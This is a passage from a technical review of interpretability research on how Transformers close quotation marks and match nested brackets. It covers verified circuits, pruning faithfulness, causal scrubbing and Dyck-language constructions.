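Calibration did not create a second route around the program, because that would have made the lesioned model better at the task, which the identity rules out. In the toy calculation, calibration can change a but not b.

This is stronger than penalizing bypasses, because the identity holds for every choice of φ. With a penalty, training can still produce a bypass if it lowers the rest of the loss by more than the penalty adds.

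Under the identity, calibration could still shrink a to zero if b is already large enough, so it does not force the model to use the program. The identity also does not determine how large b was initially.

### Three edges

The final circuit is a single chain:

embedding → MLP 0 → program head 7.11 → logits

MLP 0 is the model's first MLP layer, and 7.11 is head 11 in layer 7. In the invented prompt `She whispered "come back`, the embedding turns the quotation mark into a vector, and MLP 0 transforms that vector at the same position. The program head attends to that position, reads what MLP 0 wrote there, and writes a signal at the end of the prompt that raises the logit of one closing quote relative to the other.

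Somani checked this circuit on 1,280 prompts:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference program | 1,280 of 1,280 prompts |
| Invariance | 1,280 of 1,280 prompts |
| Edge necessity | 640 prompts for each edge on which deleting it changes the decision |
| Robustness | Verified at a radius of 0.01; the smallest certified radius is 0.01515 |

The circuit's structure explains most of these results. MLP 0 works on one position at a time, so its output at the opener depends only on the opener's token and, in a GPT-2-style model, its position. If the rule selects only the opener, the words between it and the end of the prompt cannot affect the logits. The proof then requires showing only that the rule does this in all 1,280 prompts and that the remaining weights give the right sign for each opener at each position where it occurs.

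Any single chain would give the same 640 witnesses per edge if the domain is balanced, because cutting an edge makes the circuit wrong on half of the prompts.

On the least robust prompt, the most damaging change at a radius of 0.01 uses up about two thirds of the margin (0.01/0.01515), so the robustness result has a little slack.

Checking all this took 66.61 seconds. For each prompt, the verifier uses exact fractions to work out whether each LeakyReLU neuron receives a positive or a negative input, then reduces the circuit to two exact logits. Comparing the logits took no measurable solver time. The solver therefore doesn't search for anything, and the proof is closer to arithmetic than to the reasoning about unknown inputs that usually requires a solver. The exact fractions do rule out rounding errors. Somani tested this shortcut against a full encoding of the circuit on eight prompts,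 and the two agreed.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) observes that formal guarantees for circuits have so far come from small models, because the proof techniques scale poorly. Somani applies his method to a model of about 124 million parameters by using only one of its 12 MLP layers and one of its 144 heads in the proof. Because the proof leaves out most of the model, he suggests that the method might work on ordinary models with softmax attention, but he has not tested this.

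The modification raised perplexity on ordinary text from 24.67 to 25.57. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so lower is better. The loss increased by about 0.036, roughly four times the increase from removing all 25 LayerNorms. The original attention presumably did other useful things on web pages that a rule written for quotation marks does not.

### The backup route

Because of the identity, calibration adds no bypass, so any bypass in the finished model was already in the frozen one. Somani measured it by removing parts of the frozen model and counting how many of the 1,280 decisions stayed correct. The table shows his two counts alongside the edge test on the isolated circuit.

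| Starting point | Removed | Decisions still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Three-edge circuit alone | Any one edge | 640 (50 percent) |
| Untouched full model | The two selected heads | 1,256 (98.1 percent) |
| Untouched full model | The whole selected circuit | 710 (55.5 percent) |

The model has another way to close the string on 98.1 percent of the prompts, so deleting the two selected heads from the original model would stop it from matching quotation marks on only 24 prompts. The heads are therefore not necessary to the model in the usual sense. Each edge is necessary only within the three-edge circuit, where everything that could take over has already been deleted.

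The backup also remains in the calibrated model. If the programs occupy the same two heads, removing those heads from the calibrated model leaves exactly the same network as removing them from the original model, with the same 1,256 correct decisions.

The two heads may contribute a lot even so, because the count records only whether the correct candidate still leads. Suppose the correct quotation mark leads by 4 logits and the heads supply 3 of them. Deleting the heads leaves a lead of 1, so the decision counts as a success even though three quarters of the lead is gone. Comparing the margins before and after the deletion would show how much each route contributes.

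In the last row of the table, removing the whole selected circuit brings the model close to the 640 expected from blind guessing on a balanced set, so the backup depends on something in that circuit. This result does not show where the backup runs. If the selected circuit includes MLP 0, as the final one does, removing the circuit damages the input to every later layer, and the model could lose many abilities at once.

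In a test like the one in that last row, Gao and colleagues mean-ablated the nodes in their circuits and left the rest of each sparse model intact. Performance on the tasks fell severely. This is evidence that the circuits are necessary in the full model, which Somani's edge test does not provide. But they removed whole circuits, so their result does not rule out backups for individual heads either.

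### What the proof leaves out

The 1,280 prompts are the 768 development prompts and 512 test prompts from the final search, including the one on which the 17-edge circuit failed. Somani used all of them to choose the program, calibrate the weights, extract the circuit and verify it. He therefore had none left for a separate test, and he doesn't claim a result on new prompts. This matters because bracket circuits in the earlier searches failed on new prompts.

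This circuit gives more reason for optimism than those did. If the rule selects only the opener, the circuit can fail on a new prompt only when the prompt contains an opener outside the domain, puts a familiar opener at a new position, or causes the rule to select another token, however unusual its words are. Still, the solver did find a counterexample outside the domain, which Somani records to mark where the guarantee stops.

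The proof also covers only the circuit, not the influence of the other heads and MLP layers, which add to the logits in the complete modified model. He does not claim that the original model closes quotes this way. He chose the rule for the answers it gives, trained the weights that read its output, and calls the result a "calibrated artifact".

Somani leaves a bracket version at this scale for future work. As of early October 2026, no one else appears to have published one, or an independent replication of the quote circuit. The nearest later work on brackets is by Lee and colleagues, who tested Transformer Programs on well-formed strings of one or two kinds of bracket. Their best baseline programs gave fully correct answers on 98.60 and 95.75 percent of the sampled test strings. Because the task and architecture are different, these results neither confirm nor contradict Somani's.

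A three-edge bracket circuit might be no harder to construct, because nothing in the chain is specific to quotation marks. A rule could select `[` or `{`, and the trained matrices would only have to turn the difference between the two into a preference for `]` or `}`. But if many heads already contribute to closing brackets, the new program would operate alongside them, and deleting it might change even fewer answers than deleting the two quote heads did. Somani suggests that such diffuse behaviors may need "relocation", a kind of fine-tuning that moves the behavior into the symbolic part while preserving the identity, but he has not yet shown how to do this.

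If a bracket circuit can be built with three edges, the contrast in his abstract between three edges for quotes and all 144 heads for brackets would be much weaker.

### How much it resembles the weight-sparse circuit

At a coarse level, this circuit looks like the string-closing circuit of Gao and colleagues. In both, the first MLP layer processes the opening quote, and one later attention head carries the quote's type to the end of the string, where it determines the logits.

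Much of the similarity between the two circuits comes from the task, which no model can solve without attention, or from the construction. During training, the weight-sparse model learned a detector for the opening quote, which the attention head uses as its key. Somani replaced this detector with a rule, so his circuit cannot be evidence of how a trained model finds the opening quote.

The route through MLP 0 is more interesting because Somani does not appear to have imposed it. The program head could have read the opener's embedding directly, but the extracted circuit has no such edge. This suggests that the first MLP layer makes the type of quotation mark easier to read in both models. Gao and colleagues identify two neurons and what each responds to. Somani treats the entire layer as one node, which has 3,072 neurons in a standard GPT-2 small, and does not say which neurons matter or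 what they compute, so the two circuits cannot be compared in much more detail.

### Approximate programs for many heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) also replace attention heads with programs, but they aim for rough descriptions of as many heads as possible in ordinary pretrained models, and they don't prove anything about these heads.

Their method starts from examples of where a head attends in simple stories. Another language model reads a summary of the examples and writes a Python function that predicts the attention pattern from the text. The researchers score the function by its overlap with the real pattern,

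overlap = Σ min(A_ij, Â_ij) / Σ max(A_ij, Â_ij),

where A_ij is the real weight from position i to position j, Â_ij is the predicted one, and both sums run over all pairs. After one round of feedback and revision, they keep the better version. For about $150 in fees, this produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. For 95.8 percent of the GPT-2 heads, a program written for some other head fitted better than the head's own, so many of the programs seem to describe common patterns more than individual heads.

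Hayes and colleagues then inserted the best-fitting programs into the models and left the rest of each head unchanged. With programs in a quarter of the heads, perplexity rose by 16 percent on average in the best case they report. Accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks did not fall significantly until they had replaced more than 30 to 40 percent of the heads. They conclude that the programs can "almost completely capture the functional role" of that share of heads.

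This conclusion has the same problem as retraining in the small model, where good performance with a program installed did not show that the program was doing anything. Hayes and colleagues also ran the right control, which is to delete the heads. GPT-2 did about as well on the benchmarks with heads deleted as with programs in their place, until roughly half of the heads were gone. In TinyLlama, the two conditions were nearly indistinguishable up to about a third. Benchmark scores therefore don't show whether the programs for those heads are faithful. The perplexity results are better evidence, because in GPT-2 and Llama-3B perplexity was lower with programs than with deletion at every level tested.

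A program can also have high overlap with a head but miss the behavior that matters for quote closing. If a 20-token prompt has an opening quote in the middle, a head might attend to that quote from the last position and to the first token from the other 19. A program that always attends to the first token gets those 19 positions right. The minimums add up to 19 and the maximums to 21, so the overlap is about 0.90, but the program has lost the one connection that carries the type of the quotation mark. Hayes and colleagues caution that many of the heads they group together attend mainly to the first token but occasionally do something else. Somani avoids this failure by accepting a program only if it gets every decision in the domain right, but he has to choose the task before he can look for the program.

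## Whether a pruned circuit shows what the model does

The 12-node string-closing circuit gives the right answers when pruning freezes every other node at its average. This doesn't establish whether the full model, with all its nodes active, closes strings the same way. Gao and colleagues' main evidence on this question is a necessity test. When they froze a circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model running, performance collapsed, and it was slightly worse when the frozen circuit was larger.

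This kind of test can expose parts that the full model does not need, such as the two heads in Somani's GPT-2-scale model, which had a backup route. But it does not show that a necessary part is specific to the task. If a circuit contains a node that supplies a constant to every later layer, deleting that node will ruin quote closing along with everything else.

A control can separate the two cases. Sheng and Fu (2026) used one in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, which studies models trained to predict proof steps in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Some of their tasks need one rule, such as proving "p or q" from p. Others combine rules, such as proving "(p or q) or r". For each combined task, they found the nodes that were in its circuit but not in the circuits for the simple tasks.

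In a model with 75 percent of its weights at zero, replacing all 20,509 of these extra nodes with averages cut accuracy on "(p or q) or r" from 97.5 to 29.5 percent, while accuracy on the matching simple tasks stayed at 100 percent. Sheng and Fu then removed a matched sample of 5,010 other nodes, and accuracy fell to zero on both the combined task and the simple ones. Both sets of nodes were necessary for the combined task, but only the extra nodes were specific to combining rules. An equivalent control for quote closing would be to delete the 12 nodes and check whether the model can still tell a for loop from a while loop.

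### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, the 2022 test based on swapping activations, is stricter. In the summary by Gao and colleagues, it has two conditions:

1. If the explanation treats two values of a node as equivalent, exchanging them must not hurt performance. The signal for "this string began with a double quote" should work equally well if it comes from a different double-quoted string.
2. If the explanation calls a node irrelevant, any value that the node takes on the training data must be an acceptable replacement.

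Mean ablation uses only one replacement value for each irrelevant node, so it is a weaker test than the second condition. Suppose the circuit gives the correct quotation mark a lead of 2 logits, and a node outside the circuit adds 3 to the lead on half of all text and subtracts 3 on the other half. The node's mean contribution is 0, so mean ablation leaves the lead at 2. Replacing the node's value with values drawn from random text would make the lead 5 or −1, and the circuit would be wrong half the time.

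In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found the second condition alone much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They tested the first condition by allowing each node only two values, one below a threshold and one above it. If a circuit still works under this restriction, its explanation need not account for the exact size of each activation. Circuits often passed, but the results were noisy and differed between tasks. This is why the circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, although Gao and colleagues think full confidence will require some variant of it.

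They still think mean ablation has little downside. Freezing nodes at their averages can put the network into states that never occur on real text, but they argue that this should harm performance much more often than it helps, so a circuit would usually look worse than it is.

That argument is convincing for nodes chosen at random, but pruning searches for sets that perform well. A model with 10,000 nodes has more than 10⁸⁷ subsets of 30, and the search may find one of the rare subsets in which an unnatural state happens to produce the right answer.

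### A circuit for a nonsense task

A replication from early 2026 suggests this does happen. Its author, a research fellow in the AI company Anthropic's Fellows Program, trained sparse and dense models on simple English stories and reimplemented the pruning method. None of the three tasks involves quotation marks, but each has two possible answers, as quote closing does.

| Task | Example of a prompt | Possible answers |
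|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | `when rita smiled,` | `he` or `she` |
| Simplified indirect object | `when leo was at the store, mia urged` | `him` or `her` |
| Question marks | `do you like it` | `?` or `.` |

In the second task, the pronoun has to match the first name, so the right answer in the example is `him`.

The main result of Gao and colleagues mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on the first two tasks. On the question-mark task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

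The author then pruned a model for a task it had never learned. The target was `is` after a male name and `when` after a female name, so the "right" continuation of `when leo smiled,` was `is`. About 30 nodes were enough to reduce the loss below 0.05, or a probability of about 0.95 for the nonsense answer. The real pronoun task took around 10 nodes.

The model already distinguishes male from female names, so the nonsense circuit only has to connect that distinction to two unrelated words. This result therefore does not show that pruning can produce arbitrary behavior. But the full model does not continue sentences this way, so a small circuit with a low loss does not prove that the model performs the task. The gap between 10 and 30 nodes suggests that circuit size is more useful when compared with the size of a circuit for a similar nonsense task.

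### Attention and meaning can change

A circuit for the real pronoun task has another problem. All its attention nodes belong to one head. In the full model, that head attends strongly from the last token to the name. In the circuit, it attends equally to every token because pruning removed all its query and key nodes. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other tokens. The circuit therefore leaves out how the full model finds the name.

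The same shortcut could work for quote closing, and the resulting circuit would omit the quote detector. Equal attention would weaken the head's output but keep its sign correct, and recalibration could restore the confidence.

The replication also found nodes whose activations meant different things before and after pruning. These are its three examples:

| Node | In the pruned circuit | In the full model |
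|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, node 1651 | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Layer 1 attention output, node 244 | Shows the first name's gender at the last token | Does not depend on the first name at the last token |
| Layer 1 MLP output, node 1455 | Separates questions from statements | Does not separate them at the end of a sentence |

The first example may be fairly harmless. Suppose the node is 1 on male names and 0 on female names in the full model, and pruning removes an input that added 1 on every name. The values become 0 and −1, which still differ by 1, but a description of when the node is active would be wrong. The other two examples are more serious because the distinction the circuit uses at that position is absent from the full model.

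### The same-gender test

The clearest failure came from the simplified indirect-object task. All the prompts used for pruning contained one male and one female name, which allows two rules to give the same answers:

| Prompt | Right answer | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| `when leo was at the store, mia urged` | `him` | `him` | `him` |
| `when leo was at the store, peter urged` | `him` | `him` | `her` |

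Only prompts with two names of the same gender can distinguish the rules. Counting only `him` and `her`, the larger of the two models tested gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on these prompts and 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts. So the model mostly follows the first name in both cases.

This model was pruned 100 times, with only the random starting point and the order of the data changed between runs. In 77 runs, the circuit reached the target loss of 0.15 on opposite-gender prompts. On same-gender prompts, many of these 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero. They followed the second rule, although the full model usually follows the first. Other runs produced circuits that generalized quite differently.

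The failed circuits need not be pure inventions of the pruning algorithm, however. The full model could use both rules, with more weight on the first. Let a be +1 if the first name is male and −1 if it is female, and let b be +1 if the second name is female and −1 if it is male. Suppose `him` leads `her` by

3a + b.

When the genders are opposite, a and b agree, and the right pronoun leads by 4. When the genders are the same, a and b disagree, but the right pronoun still leads by 2. A circuit that keeps only b is right on every opposite-gender prompt and wrong on every same-gender one. That circuit would describe a real part of the model, but not the part that decides the answer. The drop from 0.89 to 0.81 fits a mixture like this but does not prove that one exists.

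The author tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task, then used them in all 100 runs. One lucky or unlucky choice of settings may therefore have biased all the runs, so the share of bad circuits among them is not a general failure rate.

### What the replication blames

The replication used zero ablation in most of its experiments because it usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation. In hindsight, the author thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have added around 100 nodes to the circuit for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, so their circuits may suffer less from these problems.

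Normalization may also make a pruned circuit a misleading guide to the full model. These models rescale the residual stream just before computing the logits, so a tenth of the signal can have the same effect on the logits if pruning has also shrunk the stream to a tenth of its size. For example, if the full model writes 5 units in the direction of the right answer and the stream has an overall size of 10, rescaling leaves 0.5. If a circuit writes 0.5 units and the stream has a size of 1, rescaling also leaves 0.5.

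To prevent this, the author fixed the rescaling at its values from the full model. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. The larger model's circuits also generalized better to same-gender prompts, but the smaller model's circuits generalized worse, so normalization is not the whole explanation.

A researcher who works on decomposing model weights proposed a different remedy in the comments. The pruning algorithm should remove random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets that an adversary picks to do the most damage, instead of removing all of those nodes at once. Suppose one node outside the circuit adds 3 to the right answer's lead and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the lead unchanged, but removing only the first lowers it by 3, which could reverse the answer. Varying the subset therefore penalizes circuits that depend on such cancellations.

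An adversary that can choose different removals for each input could also break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in that input. The commenter's group therefore makes it choose one set of removals for a whole batch of inputs.

The replication's author concludes that the experiments show flaws in the pruning algorithm but provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is a good idea. But until someone repeats the size comparison with a more faithful pruning method, it is uncertain how much of sparse models' 16-fold advantage would remain.

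### The quote neurons on ordinary code

If a node has the same meaning in the full model on ordinary code, pruning cannot have created that meaning. Gao and colleagues find that this is true of some but not all of the nodes they examined. Their example is channel 83, where the string-closing head writes its result. Across their training data, the layer's output to this channel is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero outside strings. They acknowledge that they picked an especially clean example.

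The values outside strings also indicate that the diagram omits a mechanism for switching the signal off after a string ends. In the simplified circuit, the head attends to an opener wherever it occurs, so the signal should persist. The full model may switch it off by responding to the closing quote.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the circuit's two MLP neurons one weight at a time. In the unpruned model, on a public collection of Python code, one neuron fires on double quotes and the other on single quotes. This supports the separate roles that the circuit suggests for them.

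Their method asks where in a text each weight matters. They set the weight to zero, see which predictions change, and have a language model write a short Python rule that describes those positions. The rule might say, for instance, that the current token contains a single quote. Then they measure the loss in four conditions, shown here with invented numbers:

| Condition | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.000 |
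| Weight removed everywhere | 2.010 |
| Weight restored only where the rule applies | 2.001 |
| Weight restored only where the rule does not apply | 2.009 |

Removing the weight costs 0.010. Restoring it where the rule applies recovers 0.009 of that, or 90 percent, and restoring it everywhere else recovers 10 percent. The score is

min(recovery, 1 − inverse),

where "inverse" is the share recovered where the rule does not apply. Here both terms are 0.9. A weight counts as interpretable if its score is at least 0.75 and the rule covers no more than half of all positions. Without that limit, the rule "everywhere" would recover everything and explain nothing.

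Among the weights that feed the double-quote neuron, one that matters inside strings assigned to a variable has a description that scores 0.99, and one that matters around quotes in dictionaries has a description that scores 1.00. For the single-quote neuron, the descriptions of two weights score 0.98 and 0.93. Other weights lack a good description, with scores of 0.00 and 0.34. The high scores show that the neurons handle quotation marks in several settings that do not appear in the task's `("` and `('` prompts.

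One weight in the circuit helps stop the model from closing a string too early. The best score for a rule using only the current token was −0.98. A score that low means the rule was worse than useless, because either restoring the weight where the rule applied increased the loss, or restoring it everywhere else recovered far more than the original damage. Allowing the rule to use tokens up to eight positions back raised the score to 0.83. The rule needs some context because the same quotation mark can open or close a string.

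This weight also affects when the model closes a string. The quote-closing task cannot show this because it only tests which mark the model uses.

These scores show when a weight matters, not what it computes. They also depend on how strict the test is. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, apparently an earlier version of the work in ICML's 2026 programme, reports rates of 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim get matching figures when they check once on new text. The lower rates given earlier, such as 15 percent for the sparse code model, come from a stricter test, which requires a reliably high score across ten new samples. That test lowers every rate but increases the relative advantage of sparse models.

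### When do two models share a circuit?

Sheng and Fu show that checking a circuit further by looking for it in another model can easily mislead. They extracted circuits from a dense model and from one with 75 percent of its weights equal to zero, then listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit. The number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either was 0.666, which is roughly the value for two lists that share eight heads.

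But many heads had the same number of connections, and the program broke ties by taking heads in numerical order. If heads 1 to 50 are tied in both models, this rule puts heads 1 to 10 on both lists. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, using the same extracted circuits, the overlap fell to 0.028.

The overlap between groups of connections was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a random baseline that accounted for the connections' scores. Even two extractions from the same model need such a baseline. Their overlap was 0.78 to 0.80, but in the sparse model the baseline was already 0.75 to 0.77.

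Comparisons of circuit size were more stable. Sheng and Fu ranked three training conditions by the size of the resulting circuits. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or changed how they represented queries and keys, but it changed when they raised the permitted loss from 0.04 to 0.08. Gao and colleagues' size comparison is therefore stronger because they ran it over a range of losses.

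Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report the extraction rule, the loss threshold, the tie-breaking method and a random baseline. Their own circuits are very different from a 12-node diagram. Even the kind closest to the pruned circuits of Gao and colleagues contained about a quarter of the candidate nodes on average, or some 42,000 nodes, at the main loss threshold. Still, a baseline is needed to judge the resemblance between the string-closing circuit and Somani's GPT-2-scale circuit. Both use the first MLP layer and a later attention head, but nobody has measured how often unrelated circuits would look equally similar at that level of detail.

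### The warnings applied to the string-closing circuit

The string-closing circuit handles the missing-attention problem better than the others. Its head keeps a key that responds to openers, so pruning did not reduce the head to equal attention. The circuit does simplify the query to a constant, but the earlier test on ordinary code supports this as a good approximation in the full model.

The two neurons and the output channel are also unlikely to change meaning, because there are published results for them on ordinary code. For the other nine of the 12 nodes, the diagram depends more on how they behave on the task's prompts.

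The necessity test partly addresses the nonsense-task problem. Pruning could assemble unrelated parts into a circuit that works in isolation, but removing that circuit should not specifically ruin the model's ability to close strings. A more direct control would be to prune the same model for the reversed task, in which `("` requires `')` and `('` requires `")`. If the resulting circuit also had about 12 nodes, the small size of the real circuit would be much weaker evidence.

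Generalization is the least settled of the four problems. When a prompt contains only one string, "copy the opener of the current string" and "copy any opener" give the same answer, just as the two pronoun rules did on opposite-gender prompts. As in the earlier two-string example, the simplified circuit should have trouble when a finished string used the other kind of quotation mark. The full model may do better, since channel 83 returns to near zero outside strings. OpenAI has released the weights and the pruned circuits, so anyone can test both the full model and the circuit on such prompts. If only the circuit fails, the diagram is missing the part of the mechanism that keeps one string separate from the next.

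## Brackets that nest

In nested matching, the model has to copy the type of the most recent opener that is still open, which is `[` after `([{}`.

A stack keeps track of that opener. Here is how it processes `([]`:

| Token | Stack afterwards | Depth | Closing bracket allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | `(` | 1 | `)` |
| `[` | `( [` | 2 | `]` |
| `]` | `(` | 1 | `)` |

The third token removes `[` from the stack, which leaves `(` on top.

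### Dyck languages

Researchers usually study nesting with Dyck languages, which are sets of strings that contain only correctly nested brackets. Dyck-(k, m) allows k types of bracket and a maximum depth of m, where depth is the number of openers so far minus the number of closers. The string `([])` belongs to Dyck-(2, 2), `((()))` is too deep for it, and `([)]` belongs to no Dyck language.

With one type of bracket, a model only has to track depth. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives a two-layer recipe for recognizing balanced strings of this kind. The first layer computes the running balance of openers and closers by attending equally to all earlier tokens, and the second collects any errors. With several types, the model must also track which opener is on top of the stack. Dyck-(20, 10) has about 10.8 trillion possible stacks, far too many for a small model to learn a separate response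 to each.

### Finding the top of the stack in two layers

In 2020, Michael Hahn proved that Transformers whose heads each attend to a single position cannot recognize Dyck languages of unlimited depth, even with one type of bracket. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, showed that limiting the depth removes this obstacle. They argue that the limit is realistic for human language, where clauses are rarely embedded more than three deep.

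One of their constructions has a layer for each level of depth, plus a final one. Each layer cancels the innermost pairs of brackets, which exposes the next pairs out. The other construction has only two layers, whatever the maximum depth. It computes the depth at every position and then uses it to look up the top of the stack.

In the first layer of this second network, a head attends equally to all tokens so far, with a value of +1 for openers and −1 for closers. At position i, where the depth is d_i, it therefore writes d_i / i. The weight-sparse bracket-depth circuit makes errors on long lists because of a similar division by length. Yao and colleagues undo the division with layer normalization, which removes factors common to a whole vector. The result is a vector whose direction depends only on the depth:

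u_i = (cos θ, sin θ), where θ = arctan(d_i / (m + 2 − d_i)).

In the second layer, the last position i scores every position j by

20m² (u_i · u_j) + j/n + 2o_j,

where n is the length of the string and o_j is 1 for an opener and 0 for a closer. The first term favors positions at the same depth as i, the second favors recent positions, and the third favors openers. The head attends to the highest score, which belongs to the most recent opener at the current depth. That opener is the top of the stack.

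For `([]`, with m = 2 and n = 4, the scores at the last token are:

| Token | Same depth | Recent | Opener | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 80.00 | 0.25 | 2 | 82.25 |
| `[` | 71.55 | 0.50 | 2 | 74.05 |
| `]` | 80.00 | 0.75 | 0 | 80.75 |

The head selects `(`, so the model can answer `)`.

A head in the first layer could not do this lookup reliably. The strings `([[]]` and `(([[]` both have `(` at position 1, `[` at position 3 and `]` at position 5, but the top of the stack is at position 1 in the first string and position 3 in the second. A first-layer head's score for each candidate depends only on the candidate's token, the last token and their positions. The head must therefore rank positions 1 and 3 in the same order in both strings, and that order is wrong for one of them.

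### Can training find such a solution?

The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training might not produce them. Yao and colleagues trained Transformers on strings of up to 700 tokens with 8 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10, then tested them on strings of up to 1,400. Models with at least two layers were nearly perfect at the training lengths. On longer strings, the usual learned and sine-wave position encodings failed, and only models that represented position as a single steadily increasing number stayed nearly perfect. With this encoding, two-layer models scored over 94 percent on longer strings in all 16 languages tested, which had up to 128 bracket types and a depth of up to 15.

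*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) reports a less favorable result. Its small Transformers learned strings with two types of bracket and a maximum depth of 4 at every string size tested, up to 256. But when models trained on strings up to size 32 and were tested up to size 256, none of the 27 combinations of model size and position encoding passed the paper's 90 percent threshold at every size. Without a depth limit, models learned the two-type task only up to size 64, even when they trained on strings of the size they were tested on.

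The two studies' accuracies are not directly comparable. Yao and colleagues score individual closing brackets, while Altabaa and colleagues count a string as correct only if the entire output is correct. A model that gets each position right 99.5 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 256 positions right in 28 percent of strings. Altabaa and colleagues also extended the length eightfold, compared with twofold for Yao and colleagues.

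### A stack that attention maps do not show

In a map of attention weights, the lookup appears as a pattern in which each position attends to the top of its stack. *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (2020) reported patterns like this in trained models, and the construction by Yao and colleagues explains how they could work. Neither result shows that a model needs this pattern to track nesting.

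Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that this conclusion is wrong. They showed that a two-layer Transformer can solve bounded-depth Dyck languages even if every head attends equally to all tokens so far. As before, the first layer works out the type and depth of each bracket. The second layer then adds up values in which every opener cancels its own closer. For `([]`, the relevant coordinates are:

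| Token | Round, depth 1 | Square, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| `(` | +1 | 0 |
| `[` | 0 | +1 |
| `]` | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 |

The sum encodes the type and depth of each bracket that is still open. An MLP layer can read the type at the current depth, which is round, and predict `)`. Equal attention divides the sum by the number of tokens, but normalization can undo that. The model has tracked the whole stack with a uniform attention map.

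Wen and colleagues also identified what different solutions have in common. Let a be the weight that the second layer gives to a token before softmax scales the weights to add up to one, and v the value it copies from that token. For every matched pair,

a_open v_open + a_close v_close = 0.

They call this the balance condition. It is necessary for perfect prediction at every length, given certain assumptions, including that the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. If a matched pair left a small remainder, the remainders from thousands of copies of that pair would add up until, after normalization, they outweighed the bracket that is still open. The model then could not predict which type to close.

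Uniform attention can satisfy this condition exactly. A sharp lookup satisfies it approximately by giving both brackets in a closed pair almost no weight. An attention map shows only the weights, so it cannot show whether the values cancel.

To find out which attention patterns training produces, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head models on strings with two types of bracket, a maximum depth of 4 and fewer than 28 tokens. All the models reached at least 97 percent accuracy, but most did not have the stack-like pattern. Their attention maps differed from one another almost as much as random maps do. Across models trained from 40 random starting points, the average squared difference between maps on one prefix was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for purely random maps.

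A clear attention pattern can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer model to copy bracket strings. Its attention seemed to go only to closing brackets, which does not explain how it copies opening brackets. The model does not need attention for this task, because the residual stream already carries each token to its own output.

They extend the warning to individual weight matrices. With high probability, a sufficiently large Transformer with random weights can be pruned to approximate any given smaller Transformer. Two pruned networks can therefore compute different functions even if they have one weight matrix in common. The theorem also makes the pruned circuit for a nonsense task less surprising, but it concerns much larger random networks and does not show how often pruning a trained model goes wrong.

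Later work by Altabaa and colleagues supports the point about uniform attention. They proved that the programming language C-RASP can express Dyck languages with any fixed number of bracket types and any fixed maximum depth. In C-RASP, information moves between positions only through counts of earlier tokens, and these programs compile into Transformers with uniform attention.

Wen and colleagues object to inferring an algorithm from one component, but say that a circuit-level account of a particular model remains possible. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) gives a small example. It translates a one-layer model, trained on one type of bracket nested at most two deep, into a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a Transformer. The program matched all the model's answers in the test. The paper also notes that the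 unbalanced attention Wen and colleagues found may eventually cause errors on very long inputs. This fits Wen and colleagues' experiments, in which a training penalty that encouraged balanced attention improved accuracy on prefixes of 400 to 500 brackets.

### Information that a model contains and information it uses

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, intervened on attention maps rather than only inspecting them. They trained two-layer models with one head per layer on Dyck-(20, 10). The models had 15,000 to 135,000 parameters and chose the correct closing bracket 98.2 to 100 percent of the time when its opener was at least ten positions back.

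The researchers looked for information about the current depth, the distance between two brackets, measured in steps through the tree that the nesting forms, and the top of the stack. For depth and distance, they trained probes, which are simple linear models that predict a variable from the residual stream. They measured the stack top mainly by how much attention the second layer gave it.

They then deleted the depth and distance probes' directions from the residual stream. They also blocked the second layer's attention to the one position holding the top of the stack.

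| Information | How clearly it appears | Effect of the intervention on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Correlation of 0.67 with the true depth | No drop on the harder languages |
| Distance | Correlation of 0.35 with the true distance | No measurable drop after deleting two directions |
| Stack top | About 98 to 99.7 percent of attention | Drop of 96.7 percentage points on the harder languages |

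Blocking attention to a random position instead lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. The harder languages had up to 40 types and a depth of up to 18. Subtracting the drop in each one from its original accuracy gives a striking pattern:

| Types | Maximum depth | Original accuracy | Accuracy after blocking | Random choice of type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| 30 | 14 | 99.81% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
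| 40 | 10 | 99.93% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 40 | 18 | 99.86% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

Without that one connection, the models do about as well as random guessing among the bracket types. They seem to have no backup route for this information, unlike the GPT-2-scale model, which still closed most quotations correctly without its two selected heads.

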